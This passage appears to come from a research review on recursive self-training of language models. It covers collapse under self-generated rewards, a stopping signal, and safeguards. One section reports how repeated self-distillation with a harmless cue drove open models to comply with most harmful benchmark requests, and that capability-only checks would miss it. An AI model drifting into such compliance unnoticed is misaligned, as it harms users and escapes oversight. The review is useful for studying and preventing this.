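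Training a Qwen model on votes improved it less than training on correct answers, even though the updates were in nearly the right direction. After 20 steps, the model's score on MATH-500 when it voted among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes, and to 84.5% with training on correct answers.

Other self-made rewards have similar problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on voting and on the model's confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended mostly on how well the original model's confidence matched its correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one model, specialised in maths, stayed stable during long training on votes, and even that model collapsed when the reward was its own confidence. Refined voting methods can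 reduce the bias, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Coding skill that rose and collapsed

Continued training on a model's own answers can go wrong even when the judge is reliable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen models on competitive programming problems, using a program that ran each solution and marked it pass or fail. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the problems and the reward had not changed. Lin argues that training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model to a few brittle ones.

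That was a single run, but shorter runs showed the same pattern. Lin trained the model in ten stages of 20 steps, each starting where the last ended. Over five such runs, the final success rate averaged 11.8%. Training with GRPO instead raised this to 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of each stage.

A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model did not prevent the collapse. In a test with three stages of 50 steps, the success rate peaked at 94% or higher in every stage, then ended at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty. Without one, it ended at 6%, 75% and 22%.

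Lin also restarted training from different checkpoints. A stage started from the peak at step 50 ended at 81%, and one started from the collapsed model at step 150 ended at 0%. But the average success rates over the two stages were 27% and 24%, which makes the contrast less clear. Scores evidently varied widely from step to step, so the 81% peak in the long training run may also be partly luck.

This kind of training can collapse even when the verdicts are correct, as they were in these experiments. Because a program supplied those verdicts, the results are not evidence that self-judgement caused the collapse.

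### When another round has nothing left to teach

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign that appears before accuracy falls. They studied R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another answers each several times. The most common answer becomes the label, and both models train on the results before the next round.

Their measure, called learnable information gain, estimates how much a round's text differs from the previous round's. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then compare how hard it finds the old and new text to predict:

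Cₜ = (average −ln p per token in round t) − (average −ln p per token in round t − 1),

where the small model, trained only on round t − 1, supplies the probabilities. If the old text averages 1.2 and the new text 1.5, the gain is 0.3. With a perfect fit, Cₜ equals the KL divergence of the new round's text from the old round's, plus the change in entropy.

The researchers ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on held-out maths problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it had lost some solutions altogether. The average number of different correct solutions it found per problem also fell, from 2.6 to 1.4.

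The same rise and fall occurred with all six methods tested, including SPIN, which trains on example answers, so the decline was not limited to closed loops. In each case, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. Choosing the best checkpoint in hindsight would have added only 0.8 points.

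The measure detects new text, which need not be correct or useful. A round of unfamiliar nonsense would have a high gain. A gain of zero doesn't prove that two rounds contain the same text, because a loss of variety can cancel out a difference between them. The measure worked as a stopping signal in these experiments, but it cannot replace checking whether the answers are right.

### Safe answers that produced an unsafe model

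Repeated training can damage behaviour that nobody is measuring. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, and 20 harmful requests that both refused or answered safely. They then repeatedly trained each model towards the answers it would give with a short cue, such as "Excellent", in its context.

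This is self-distillation with a cue in place of feedback. The model writes its answers without the cue in the on-policy version, as in SDPO, and with the cue in its context in the off-policy version. After every update, the new weights serve as both student and self-teacher.

The researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the training. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. On-policy training with the same cue raised it to between 47% and 57%. The irrelevant cue "I like Owls" also raised compliance, to 89% for Phi-4 after off-policy training and 73% for Qwen3 after on-policy training. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", left harmful behaviour about the same or reduced it.

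The effect was milder with simulated users. In the on-policy version, another model played an engaged or practical user with instructions to praise every answer, for example by writing "I appreciate the clear and firm response" after a refusal. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 55%, since the user also praised compliant answers once they began to appear. In the off-policy version, the user stated a harmless preference before the answer, such as a liking for clear explanations, and compliance reached 64%.

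Training only on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the effect. The researchers therefore used answers from an already misaligned model to search for harmless prompts that, when trained on, would make harmful answers more probable. Training only on those prompts did cause the effect. The table shows SORRY-Bench compliance after off-policy training with "Excellent".

| Training prompts | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
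|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Specially selected harmless | 83% | 70% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the shift. The trained models did differ from the originals mainly in those tokens.

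Suppose an opening that leads to compliance starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and the cue multiplies those odds by 1.5. If each round trains that increase fully into the weights, and the cue then multiplies the new odds by 1.5 again, the odds are about even after 17 rounds. With a frozen self-teacher, they would stop at 1.5 to 1,000. The real process must be more complicated, because putting the cue in the original model's context did not raise overall compliance and sometimes lowered it.

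Compliance did not rise when the original model remained the teacher, and it fell slightly after ordinary training on that model's 20 safe answers. Both results support the idea that repetition matters. In the recursive version, larger Qwen3 models were affected more. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights, and rose by 64 points in the one with 32 billion.

These results come from two families of fairly small open models, trained on only 20 prompts at a time and scored by automated judges. The original models already complied with more than a quarter of the harmful requests in the benchmark. For each set-up, the researchers excluded models that often wrote nonsense, then reported the checkpoint that scored as most harmful on a separate set of questions, so the figures describe the models at their worst.

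A model can comply with a request without giving dangerous help. After training on the selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83% of SORRY-Bench requests but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT, a test that also rates how harmful an answer is.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The evidence is clearest for outside checks, particularly when they control what enters the training data. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and learn to predict their output. A check ran each program twice and admitted it to the training data only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

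With this check, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the model was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% with every reward tested. Rewarding the true output did not help, because the training data filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run. When the check was removed in a simpler language where every program has one definite output, a model rewarded for the true output stayed near its starting level, but models rewarded for agreement still got worse.

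Fresh data helps if it contains something the model hasn't learned. After their stopping rule ended a run, Wang and colleagues trained the model further on outside problems similar to those it had failed, which raised its average maths score by another 2.1 points. Li, Sun and Deng cite earlier work in which mixing real data into every round reduced collapse. Adding harmless prompts is a weaker remedy when the model still writes all the answers. In the misalignment experiments, compliance rose sharply even when 15 of the 20 prompts were harmless.

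A frozen teacher prevented progressive misalignment, and a slowly changing one can stabilise other kinds of self-training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) took its labels from a teacher whose weights were a moving average of the model's own. These labels stayed more accurate than ordinary majority votes, whose accuracy briefly improved and then fell to nearly zero. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO needed a slowly changing self-teacher. Nobody has yet shown that a slowly changing teacher is enough to prevent progressive misalignment.

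A fixed teacher also limits what the model can learn. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen original model were almost as accurate as votes from the current one, but gave much less of the useful update.

Testing between rounds lets a developer stop training in time and go back to a good checkpoint. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to identify when performance peaked. When Lin passed on the best checkpoint from each stage and shortened the next stage accordingly, the final success rate averaged 22.2% instead of 11.8%, but over only three runs.

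The tests also have to cover behaviour that the training was not meant to change. The models that had learned to comply with nearly every harmful request did as well as before on school maths and on following instructions, so a developer who checked only those abilities between rounds would have had no reason to stop training.
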